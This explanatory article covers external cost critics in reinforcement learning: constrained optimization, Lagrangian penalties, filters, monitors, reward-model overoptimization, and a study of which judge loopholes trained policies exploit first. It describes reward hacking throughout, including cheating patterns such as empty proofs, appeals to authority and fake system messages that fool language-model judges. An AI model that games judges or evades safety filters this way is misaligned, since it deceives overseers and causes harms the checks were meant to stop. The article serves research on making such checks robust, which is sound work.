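# External cost critics and capable policies: how critics are worked around and when they hold

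## What an external cost critic is and where it attaches

An external cost critic is a component outside an artificial agent that estimates how much harm the agent's behaviour causes and uses the estimate to score, penalize or block that behaviour. The agent pursues reward, a number that measures success at its task. Roboticists use such critics to keep robots from straining their joints, and language model developers use them to penalize harmful or dishonest answers during training.

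The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. The true cost is the harm the designers want to limit, whether or not anything measures it. A critic only estimates the true cost, and most problems with external critics start with errors in that estimate.

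Suppose an agent tidies the files on someone's computer and is rewarded for sorting files and freeing disk space. Its designers worry that it will permanently delete something the owner wanted to keep, so they add a critic that estimates the chance of such a deletion.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The usual formal statement of "do the task but limit the harm" is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a) and a cost budget d. If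 R(π) is the expected discounted total of rewards under policy π, and C(π) the expected discounted total of costs, the problem is:

maximize R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Suppose the file agent incurs a cost of 1 for each wanted file it destroys, and the budget is 0.01 per session, or one lost file in a hundred sessions. A brisk policy earns an average reward of 10 per session and loses 0.05 files. A careful policy earns 8 and loses 0.005. Only the careful policy meets the budget, but an agent that works briskly in one session out of nine and carefully in the rest meets it exactly and earns about 8.2. An optimal policy in a CMDP may therefore have to randomize. A budget on expected cost also permits some violations, and a policy that maximizes reward will tend to commit as many as the budget allows. Where a single violation is intolerable, designers can require the limit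 to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give torque limits on robot arms and minimum distances between cars as examples, and note that such constraints are hard to learn, so engineers often enforce them with an external filter.

Designers keep cost separate from reward because an agent may accept a penalty that is only subtracted from its reward. Bista (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that even if a collision subtracts 100 points, the agent may still choose it if it expects more reward elsewhere or if the designer has scaled the penalty badly.

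The cost of the current step is not enough for learning, because a harmless action can lead to a loss ten steps later. The cost value function V(s) is the expected discounted total of future costs when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. Moving a file to the recycle bin destroys nothing, but its cost value is high if the policy empties the bin at the end of every session. In the narrow sense used in reinforcement learning, a cost critic is a network that estimates V or Q, while "critic" alone more often means a network that predicts reward. When the cost is a yes-or-no signal of catastrophic failure that ends the episode, the undiscounted cost value is the probability of failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses it in that form.

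The Lagrangian method reduces the constrained problem to ordinary reward maximization by putting a price on cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative. The policy maximizes r(s, a) − λc(s, a), and after each batch of experience the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a small step size.

λ rises when cost exceeds the budget and falls when cost is below it. In the file example, the two policies tie at a λ of about 44. Below that value, the brisk policy has the higher penalized total, so training favours it, cost exceeds the budget and λ rises. Above it, the careful policy has the higher total, so cost drops below the budget and λ falls. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes this oscillation in practice and proposes update rules to dampen it. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization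 for Continuous Control* (2019) warns that adjusting λ this way often leads to constraint violations during training, since λ may at any given moment be too low to make a safe policy the best one.

The update needs a value for C(π), and systems differ in where they get it. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) uses the safety costs that the agent incurred in previous episodes. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a method for making language models helpful and harmless, uses the average output of a cost model trained on human labels. The source matters because a critic can miss losses. Suppose the file critic detects only 18% of the brisk policy's losses, so it gives a cost of 0.009 per session when the true cost is 0.05. Because 0.009 is under the budget, λ falls to zero, and training produces a policy whose true cost is five times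 the budget. The same update would have raised λ if it had used the true losses.

### Critics that learn with the policy and critics from outside

Bharadhwaj and colleagues train their cost critic alongside the policy. After the agent acts, the environment returns a 0 or a 1 to indicate whether it failed, and both networks update on the new data. If the policy drifts towards actions whose risk the critic underestimates, the resulting failures appear in the critic's next training batch. This requires an environment that reports true failures. It also requires some failures to occur, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns purely online must fail a few times. A file critic of this kind would need a sandbox full of expendable files and a reliable record of which ones the owner wanted.

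Designers who lack such a signal attach an external critic, which they build beforehand from other data or a general-purpose language model and hold fixed while the policy changes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used two such monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, which they trained on datasets from outside the task. The other was a large language model given a generic written description of the misbehaviour. Both monitored a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, as it trained. Because the monitors are fixed, their errors persist throughout training unless someone notices and corrects them.

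The two arrangements are not entirely distinct. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training. In each round, they collected answers from the current language model, had people label them, and trained new reward and cost models. Such retraining corrects the reward and cost models only once a round, while the policy changes with every update in between.

### As a reward or penalty during training

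A critic in the training loop scores behaviour the agent has already produced, and the training algorithm includes that score in the reward. The file agent, for example, would practise on a copy of a disk. From the log of the agent's commands, the critic would estimate, say, a 0.3 chance of irreversible deletion, and the training algorithm would subtract 0.3λ from the reward for tidiness.

Sometimes the critic's output is the entire reward. In reinforcement learning from a judge, a language model grades each answer, often by comparing it with a reference answer, and the grade is the reward. Developers use this method where no fixed rule can check an answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward.

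Both experiments used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, so it can reinforce an answer with a middling score if the rest of the group scored lower.

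Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as a trained policy gives more weight to outputs that its reference model would rarely produce. Trainers often subtract a multiple of it from the objective to keep the policy near its starting point.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), standard implementations of GRPO include the KL term. Wong and colleagues kept it and Lyu and colleagues left it out, which matters when comparing their results. KL divergence does not measure harm. A strong KL term limits how far a policy can move toward exploiting a critic's errors, but it limits useful learning just as much.

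This arrangement is meant to make the policy adapt, and every update moves it towards behaviour that scores better. The policy can adapt without access to the critic's code or weights. The file agent can reduce its penalty by moving doubtful files to an archive, or by deleting them in circumstances that the critic happens to rate as safe. Both changes raise the score, so training reinforces both.

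A critic's influence on a policy also continues after the critic is removed. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, similarly notes that a policy trained on experience generated by such a model can still carry the model's biases after deployment, even if it never uses the model again.

### As a filter before execution

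A filter sits between the policy and the environment. It receives the current state and a proposed action, then allows, blocks or replaces the action. When the file agent proposes to delete a folder of old photographs, the filter might estimate a 0.4 chance of irreversible loss, which exceeds its threshold of 0.05, and move the folder to quarantine instead. Bista describes the common mechanisms. A mask removes forbidden options from a fixed list, and a projection shifts a continuous action, such as a steering angle, to a permitted value. Engineers compute some filters, called shields, from a formal specification, and these need no learned estimate of cost.

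In the learned gate of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the agent samples an action before each step, and the critic estimates the probability that the action leads to failure. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the agent samples again, for up to 100 tries. The threshold is proportional to the permitted failure rate minus the rate in the previous round, so a run of accidents makes the gate stricter. If no sample passes, the agent executes the one with the lowest estimate. The gate therefore never stops the agent. This suits a walking robot, because standing still mid-stride is no safer, but it would suit the file agent badly, because that agent can nearly always do nothing.

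The same critic also supplies a Lagrangian penalty in the policy's training, so a single network can occupy two of the attachment points.

Whether a policy can adapt to a critic that filters its actions depends on when engineers install the critic. If the critic runs during training, the policy learns which proposals get through. If engineers add it after training, the policy's weights no longer change, although some agents adapt within a single task from what they read in their context. Repeated sampling is also a mild form of search for actions the critic will pass. Suppose that every action the policy proposes in some state is dangerous, and that the critic wrongly clears 2% of them. If its errors are independent, the chance that it clears at least one of 100 proposed actions is about 87%.

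A related design also leaves the weights unchanged but does more than accept or refuse. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) takes the constrained objective of Safe RLHF and applies its trade-off between reward and cost while a frozen language model generates text. The model doesn't learn from the critic, but the critic's errors still affect which text the system produces.

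A filter has to decide on an action before the action has any consequences. This is very valuable when harm is irreversible, but it means the filter has to predict outcomes that anyone could check the next morning, such as whether a backup of the photographs will be readable.

### As a monitor that reports afterwards

A monitor, the last of these attachments, receives the finished record, including the results of the actions, and sends a flag or a report to people but nothing back to the policy. For the file agent, this could be a nightly job that compares the disk with yesterday's index and lists the missing files that have no copy. It would catch losses that no filter could have foreseen, but too late to save the files.

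Lyu and colleagues' experiment includes a monitor of this kind alongside the judge. Rule-based detectors look for known patterns of cheating, and a separate rule-based checker compares the final answer with the correct one. The detectors matched all 6,123 labelled examples of cheating and flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions, and the checker agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses. Neither the detectors nor the checker contributes to the reward, so their results remain fair evidence of what the policy has learned, unlike the judge's grades.

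A developer can easily lose that protection. Using a monitor to clean the training data puts it in the training loop, because dropping flagged examples is a training intervention, which Wong and colleagues list alongside negative reward. Choosing the model version with the fewest flags also selects for low scores, though more weakly. The critic's independence from the agent matters too. Wang and colleagues argue that when a learned model evaluates an agent, the value of its evidence depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the agent and whether the test conditions cover those of real use.

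### Omitted harms, underestimated harms and unseen actions

People tend to use "the critic failed" for at least three different situations in which an agent with a critic does damage. The remedy for one is often useless for another.

The specification may omit the harm. Our file critic estimates irreversible deletion, so if the agent tidies a tax return into a folder that the owner shares with colleagues, the correct estimate is zero, and a more accurate critic would still miss the exposure. Dai and colleagues had their annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The list is sensible, but an answer whose only harm falls outside all 14 categories is labeled safe, and the cost model learns to score such answers as safe. Fixing this requires changing the specification, which someone can do only after thinking of the harm.

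In other cases the critic underestimates a harm it was meant to cover. It may have had too few examples of scripts that overwrite files, or it may lack a relevant fact, such as whether the backup drive is connected. Wang and colleagues make the second point about learned models in general, noting that two histories can look equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

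A deliberate bias towards caution can help here. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train their critic to overestimate the probability of failure, by adding a term that raises its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. Their bound, which holds with high probability, limits each new policy's failure probability to the permitted level, minus an amount proportional to the overestimate, plus one term for sampling error and another that grows with the distance the policy may move in a single update. In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. However, the bound relies on a critic that keeps learning from real failures, so it does not apply to a fixed external critic just because that critic is pessimistic. Too much caution would also make the file agent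 leave a lot of rubbish undeleted.

Finally, the action may never reach the critic. For example, the filter approves a request to "archive old downloads", and the script that carries it out deletes the originals without another check. Bista describes the same fault in two-level controllers, where a high-level policy picks a goal and a low-level policy picks the movements. The movements can be unsafe even when the goal is safe, so if unsafe behaviour persists, the textbook advises checking whether the filter runs at every low-level step. The same fault occurs in training when a judge reads the agent's closing summary but not its commands. In the archiving example, engineers have to route every deletion through the filter or remove the script's permission to delete. A more accurate critic would not help in any of these cases, because it still would not see the unsafe action.

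## Why optimization favours the critic's mistakes

A critic that underestimates some harms would do limited damage if the agent chose its actions without regard to the critic's score. Training on the score steers the agent towards those harms, and one line of algebra shows why. Let c be the true cost of some behaviour and ĉ the critic's estimate of it. Training maximizes r − λĉ, and adding and subtracting λc gives:

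r − λĉ = (r − λc) + λ(c − ĉ).

The designers wanted to maximize the expression in the first bracket. The last term is the amount by which the critic underestimates cost, multiplied by the weight on cost, and the agent receives it as a bonus. Where the critic overestimates cost, the term is negative and acts as a penalty.

At a λ of 44, the file agent's brisk and careful policies tie if the critic is accurate, and the brisk policy is worth 10 − 44 × 0.05 = 7.8 per session. The critic that detects only 18% of the brisk policy's losses estimates the cost at 0.009, so the same policy scores 9.6. The extra 1.8 comes entirely from files that the agent destroyed and the critic missed.

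An error that is the same for every policy doesn't change which policy is best at a given λ. If the critic's estimate were 0.004 too low per session whatever the agent did, every policy would get the same bonus. Training responds to differences in error between behaviours, so a critic's average accuracy is a poor guide to how safe it is to optimize against. A critic that is right about 99% of behaviour can still be a bad training signal if the other 1% earns high reward.

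### What the multiplier can correct

Whether the Lagrangian update can make up for these underestimates depends on whose figure for cost it uses. If designers feed it the true cost C(π), a positive λ settles only when C(π) equals the budget d. If they feed it the critic's average estimate Ĉ(π), λ settles when Ĉ(π) = d, and the true cost at that point is:

C(π) = d + (C(π) − Ĉ(π)).

The overshoot equals the average amount by which the critic underestimates the cost of the behaviour that training has selected. Because training favours behaviour whose cost the critic underestimates, the overshoot will tend to be larger than any underestimate the designers measured on the initial behaviour.

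Updating λ from true costs works well when the critic misses a constant share of every harm. If it reports 18% of each loss, λ can rise to about 5.6 times its usual level, and the penalty is then the same as an accurate critic would have given. The method works less well when the critic misses one kind of harm entirely. Suppose the file agent loses 0.03 files per session by deleting them, which the critic detects, and 0.02 by overwriting them, which the critic rates as harmless. The observed total of 0.05 is over the budget of 0.01, so λ rises and the penalty for deletion grows, while overwriting still carries no penalty. The agent may stop careless deletion altogether and still lose 0.02 files per session, and it now has a reason to overwrite where it used to delete.

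In that case λ keeps rising. The average cost returns to the budget only if the larger penalty discourages overwriting indirectly, for instance because the agent stops tidying the folders where both kinds of loss occur. Updating λ from true costs can therefore correct the average violation when the penalty at least partly tracks the harm, but it can't identify which of the policy's actions caused the rest. If λ climbs without limit, the designers can at least see that something is wrong. If λ were updated from the critic's own estimates, it would settle and they would have no such warning.

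### Searching among plans

Even without training, an agent can find a critic's errors by searching, and a planner can try far more options than a gate that allows 100 samples would permit. Suppose every unsafe plan has a true cost of 5, and a filter passes any plan whose cost it estimates at 1 or less. Suppose also that the filter's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An unsafe plan then passes only if its error is −4 or lower, which has a probability of about 0.00003. If the agent considers 1,000 unsafe plans, the chance that at least one passes is about 3%. If it considers 100,000, the chance is about 96%, even though the filter is as accurate as before.

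An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Suppose harmless plans, with a true cost of 0, are as common as unsafe ones. About 84% of the harmless plans pass, so an inspector who drew approved plans at random would find an unsafe one roughly once in 27,000 draws. The agent instead takes the approved plan with the highest reward, which may well be the one unsafe plan that got through if skipping the backup check saves time. Wang and colleagues describe the same danger in planners that search inside a learned model of the world. In their example, a robot's model no longer includes an obstacle hidden from view, so the planner selects a path through the obstacle because the way looks clear.

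Independence is the least realistic assumption in this calculation. A critic that misjudges one overwriting script will probably misjudge similar scripts too. Suppose the 100,000 unsafe plans fall into 100 families of 1,000, and the critic judges every plan in a family the same way. The agent then has only 100 independent chances, and the probability that any unsafe plan passes drops from 96% to about 0.3%. The average number of unsafe plans that pass is still about 3.2, because when one plan passes, the other 999 in its family pass too.

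When a critic makes the same error on many similar plans, the first approved unsafe plan is harder to find, but further ones are easier to find. A planner that has found one can vary it freely. Shared errors help training even more, because an update that reinforces one behaviour usually makes similar behaviour more likely too, including other plans the critic misjudges. An isolated error is much less useful because the critic correctly penalizes the surrounding plans, so a critic with random errors may be harder to exploit than an equally accurate one with a consistent blind spot.

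How much a second critic helps also depends on how closely its errors correlate with the first critic's. If the two make independent errors of the size assumed above, an unsafe plan gets past both about once in a billion tries. A second critic adds nothing if it learned from the same data and makes the same errors.

### Cost critics that learn too low a value

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that critics underestimate cost even when they keep learning from real failures.

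The algorithm trains the cost estimate for one step towards the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step. In a Q-learning version, when the agent is over its budget, the algorithm assumes that the next action will be the one with the lowest estimated cost. The lowest of several noisy estimates is, on average, below the lowest true value. For example, if two actions both have a true cost of 5, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the lower estimate is 4 three times out of four and 6 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. This error carries over into the estimates for earlier steps, so noise that averages zero biases the cost estimates downwards. Methods that train a separate policy network develop a similar bias, because the policy moves towards actions with low estimated cost. Reward critics tend to overestimate, because the algorithm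 looks for the highest estimate, so an agent with both kinds of critic can easily be too optimistic about both reward and cost.

To check this, the researchers compared the critics' estimates with the discounted cost agents actually incurred, averaged over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. They tested the PID Lagrangian method and Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy. In both methods, the critics consistently underestimated cost during training in all the environments shown. The researchers plot the gap over time but give no single figure for its size.

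Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of recent states in which the agent incurred a cost, and adds extra cost to states that resemble them. It reduces this extra cost when the critic starts to overestimate. They tested it on four navigation tasks and four simulated running tasks with a speed limit, with 10 million training steps, six random seeds per method and a cost limit of 25. MICE reduced violations substantially while earning similar or higher reward than the other methods, and in the running tasks it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Its cost estimates also moved close to the true values.

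This supports the claim that underestimation causes violations, but a further test shows that raising the estimates isn't enough by itself, because it matters where the extra cost is added. When the researchers replaced the memory with a fixed addition of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and adding 5 led to more frequent violations than adding 3. They also trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate. This reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, which they attribute to the two networks still being correlated.

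The accompanying guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. It bounds the cost after an update by the limit, minus the accumulated extra cost, plus √(2φ)γε/(1 − γ)². Here φ is the permitted size of the update and ε is the largest expected change in cost, at any state, from following the new policy instead of the old. With the study's settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times ε. That term alone exceeds the cost limit of 25 unless ε is below about 0.02. The failure bound of Bharadhwaj and colleagues contains a term of the same form.

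Unlike an external critic, all these critics received correct costs from the simulator throughout training. MICE needs those costs to detect when it has overcorrected.

Pessimistic critics, like the one Bharadhwaj and colleagues train, are designed to overestimate cost. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, use one where the agent must learn from a fixed dataset and nobody can observe the cost of its new behaviour. They also keep the policy close to the one that generated the data, and they prove that its cost can exceed that policy's cost only by an amount that grows with the distance between them. In the plan-searching example, adding 2 to every estimate cuts the chance that any of 100,000 unsafe plans passes the filter from 96% to about 0.01%, but it also cuts the share of harmless plans that pass from 84% to 16%.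 Some of the rejected plans will be the best ways to do the job. A critic that adds more where it is less certain rejects fewer harmless plans, provided that it is less certain where its errors are larger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that their pessimistic method eventually converges no more slowly than standard reinforcement learning, up to constant factors, but we can infer little from this about how much reward an agent gives up in a training run of ordinary length.

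### True reward and distance from the starting policy

The best-known measurements of this effect concern reward in language models, but the algebra is the same because a learned reward is the true reward plus an error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies.

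They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The gain in true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α governs the early gains and β governs how quickly errors erode them. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The proxy's score was still rising when the true reward began to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula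 using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data made the decline milder, but a KL penalty did not. At any KL divergence, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the true reward and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed. Among answers with a given proxy score, each extra point of that score then brings, on average, this much extra true reward:

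Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, so optimizing harder still helps, though by less than the developer expects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

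Collecting new judgements during training should reduce this second kind of error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate from their formula that covering the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds βd log k to the final true reward. For three rounds, as in Safe RLHF, that is about 1.1βd. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances from each round can be added together.

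These curves come from models several generations old, and they give no clear rule for how much preference data a given amount of optimization requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They imagine a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant, the developer has M pairwise comparisons, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point. However the developer uses the data, the average gain is at most:

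σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The best of N independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N), and each part of the bound applies this fact. A KL budget of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and in this model the comparisons carry no information about the rest. Once K is larger than about log(pM), moving further from the starting policy can't raise the bound. More data raises it slowly. With p set to 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data part of the bound by less than 40%.

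In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line in M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results barely distinguish the two curves. The evidence for √(log M) was clearer with the larger proxies, at least when the labels had no noise.

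The theorem revises the ceiling on the gain but doesn't explain the later decline. In the proof, the proxy equals the average true reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder can't reduce the expected true reward. Real proxies have errors that this ideal one lacks. Aouad and colleagues also selected among answers that a fixed model had already written, and they name policy training as a next step. For a cost critic, their result suggests that the number of labelled harms limits how much optimization the critic can usefully guide. However, neither they nor Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured safety costs.

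### When a few errors are enormous

The harm from optimization also depends on how large the rare errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed from heavy-tailed errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

Suppose a policy's average score rises by about 10 purely through critic errors in its favour. This can happen if a fraction 10/t of its answers produce errors of size t or more. That requires a KL divergence from the original policy of roughly (10/t) log((10/t)/q), where q is the probability that an answer from the original policy produces such an error.

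If q = 1/t², the error is heavy-tailed. The policy has to produce errors of 1,000 in 1% of its answers, which takes a KL divergence of about 0.09. It has to produce errors of a million in only one answer in 100,000, which takes about 0.0002. Larger errors therefore require less change to the policy, so a KL penalty provides almost no protection. If q = e^(−t), the error is light-tailed, and the required divergence stays near 10 however large the error. With normally distributed errors, the required divergence grows with t, so the most extreme errors are not worth pursuing under a KL penalty.

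Kwa and colleagues prove the general version for language models. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy, but their true reward is no better than the original's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the errors and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit.

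The same split appears when a developer accepts answers that score above a high threshold. If the critic's errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score almost always comes from one huge error, so the accepted answers are on average no better than the rest. Such a score must come partly from real quality if the errors are sufficiently light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by examining two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that the larger model would score very highly. If 1% of a policy's answers were the highest-scoring text they found, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

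The theorem shows that catastrophic policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will find them. They think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would grow together. The reassuring result for light tails assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which they say seems false in practice.

They note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. Many cost critics are already bounded because they estimate a probability between 0 and 1, so an agent can gain at most λ each time it fools one. The bound limits the agent's gain but not the damage. Losing a holiday photograph and losing the only copy of a company's accounts may both count as one missed deletion.

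### Do stronger policies exploit more?

If searching more plans finds more errors, a more capable policy should exploit a critic more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this with nine flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Each flawed reward gave a consideration the wrong weight, replaced it with something else or measured it in too small an area. The paper trained networks on each flawed reward, varying their number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored them with the intended reward.

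Five of the nine flawed rewards led to policies with low true reward, and in four of these the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all cars, although the designers wanted short journeys. Small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Large networks stopped their cars on the slip road, which left the passengers in those cars stuck but kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving quickly. The small networks' behaviour gave little warning of this, so a reward that looks adequate with a small policy may fail with a large one.

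They also varied factors other than size. Finer control over the cars reduced true reward while the flawed reward stayed about the same. Better information about infections had a similar but slight effect in the epidemic task.

The other four flawed rewards did not produce this pattern. In Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's normal score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true score. Some agents, however, exploited a simulator bug that left the plane motionless at the start of the level. Greater capability can help when the same behaviour raises both rewards, but it is harmful when it allows behaviour that raises the flawed reward at the expense of the true one.

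Gao, Schulman and Hilton got a different result with language models. They optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. But the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same for both policies, and true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A second reward model gave similar results. They caution that two sizes are too few to rule out a trend. Later work, using judges that grade against a rubric, has extended the comparison to three sizes.

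The experiments differ enough that both results can be right. Pan and colleagues trained policies from scratch, so a network's size could determine whether it found the harmful strategy at all. Both language models had already learned from large amounts of text before optimization began, and the smaller one may have been able to produce every kind of answer that the reward model overrated. The comparison at equal KL divergence also holds fixed how far each policy has moved, so it does not show whether developers will optimize stronger policies further. If they do, those policies would move further along the same declining curve.

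Gao, Schulman and Hilton also warn that their scaling laws may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. They considered their own models too weak to do this.

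## Which of a judge's flaws a trained policy finds

A policy trained against a language model judge does not exploit all of the judge's flaws. Training reinforces a bad answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Even if a judge would approve some absurd answer every time, that flaw has no effect on a policy that never writes such an answer.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in one number. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that follow some cheating pattern, and let a be the share of those answers that the judge accepts as correct. If the policy writes N answers per training step, the pattern's exposure is:

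exposure = N × p × a.

Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded cheating answers per step at the start of training.

One of their runs shows why testing the judge is not enough. The judge accepted 90% of answers that claimed to be provably correct but contained no mathematics, and 61% of answers that merely appealed to authority. The policy exploited the appeals to authority first, although a developer who tested only the judge would have worried more about the empty proofs. The policy appealed to authority in 2.1% of its answers and wrote empty proofs in only 0.6%. With 256 answers per step, the exposures were about 3.3 accepted appeals to authority and 1.4 accepted empty proofs.

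Testing only the policy can mislead too. In another run with the same judge, the policy wrote fake system messages in 1.9% of its answers and empty proofs in 1.4%. The judge accepted the empty proofs three times as often, so their exposure was higher, and the policy exploited them first.

Developers can measure both quantities before training. To find a, Lyu and colleagues gave each judge a fixed example of each pattern as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. They used fixed examples because a judge's acceptance rate for a particular text could differ from its average for the whole pattern by up to 67 percentage points. To find p, they sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy on each set of problems, about 5% of the answers it would write in one training run.

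The 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never cheated in any of the 14 ways the researchers studied, so they trained it to. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by cheating ones. Each cheating pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these rates across three random seeds so that every pattern appeared at each rate once. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge.

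The 36 main runs covered seven judges, all of which could see the reference answer. Twenty-four runs tested four of the judges on both hard and easy problems, nine tested the other three on hard problems, and three used a policy without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that type were at least 5 percentage points above their initial share in two consecutive evaluations.

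In all 12 runs where the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone put this pattern first in only 6 of those runs, and ranking them by the policy's production rate alone did so in 2. In 5 runs, the pattern exploited first ranked highest on neither measure.

The acceptance rate does better at predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploited pattern had higher exposure than an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher acceptance rate 93.7% of the time. Many patterns are harmless because the judge rejects them, and testing the judge is enough to find those.

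A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Other researchers had fine-tuned that judge from a model that was only 93.3% accurate, which the policy exploited in one of three runs. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at grading ordinary answers but more likely to accept some kinds of cheating.

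Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. In the main runs, the policy never came to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Above that level, the first exploitation came at a step number roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure, after the policy had collected 234 to 804 rewards for the pattern. In six other runs with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, exposure always predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first. Exploitation in these runs began somewhat earlier than the formula predicted, but always within the range the researchers had recorded beforehand.

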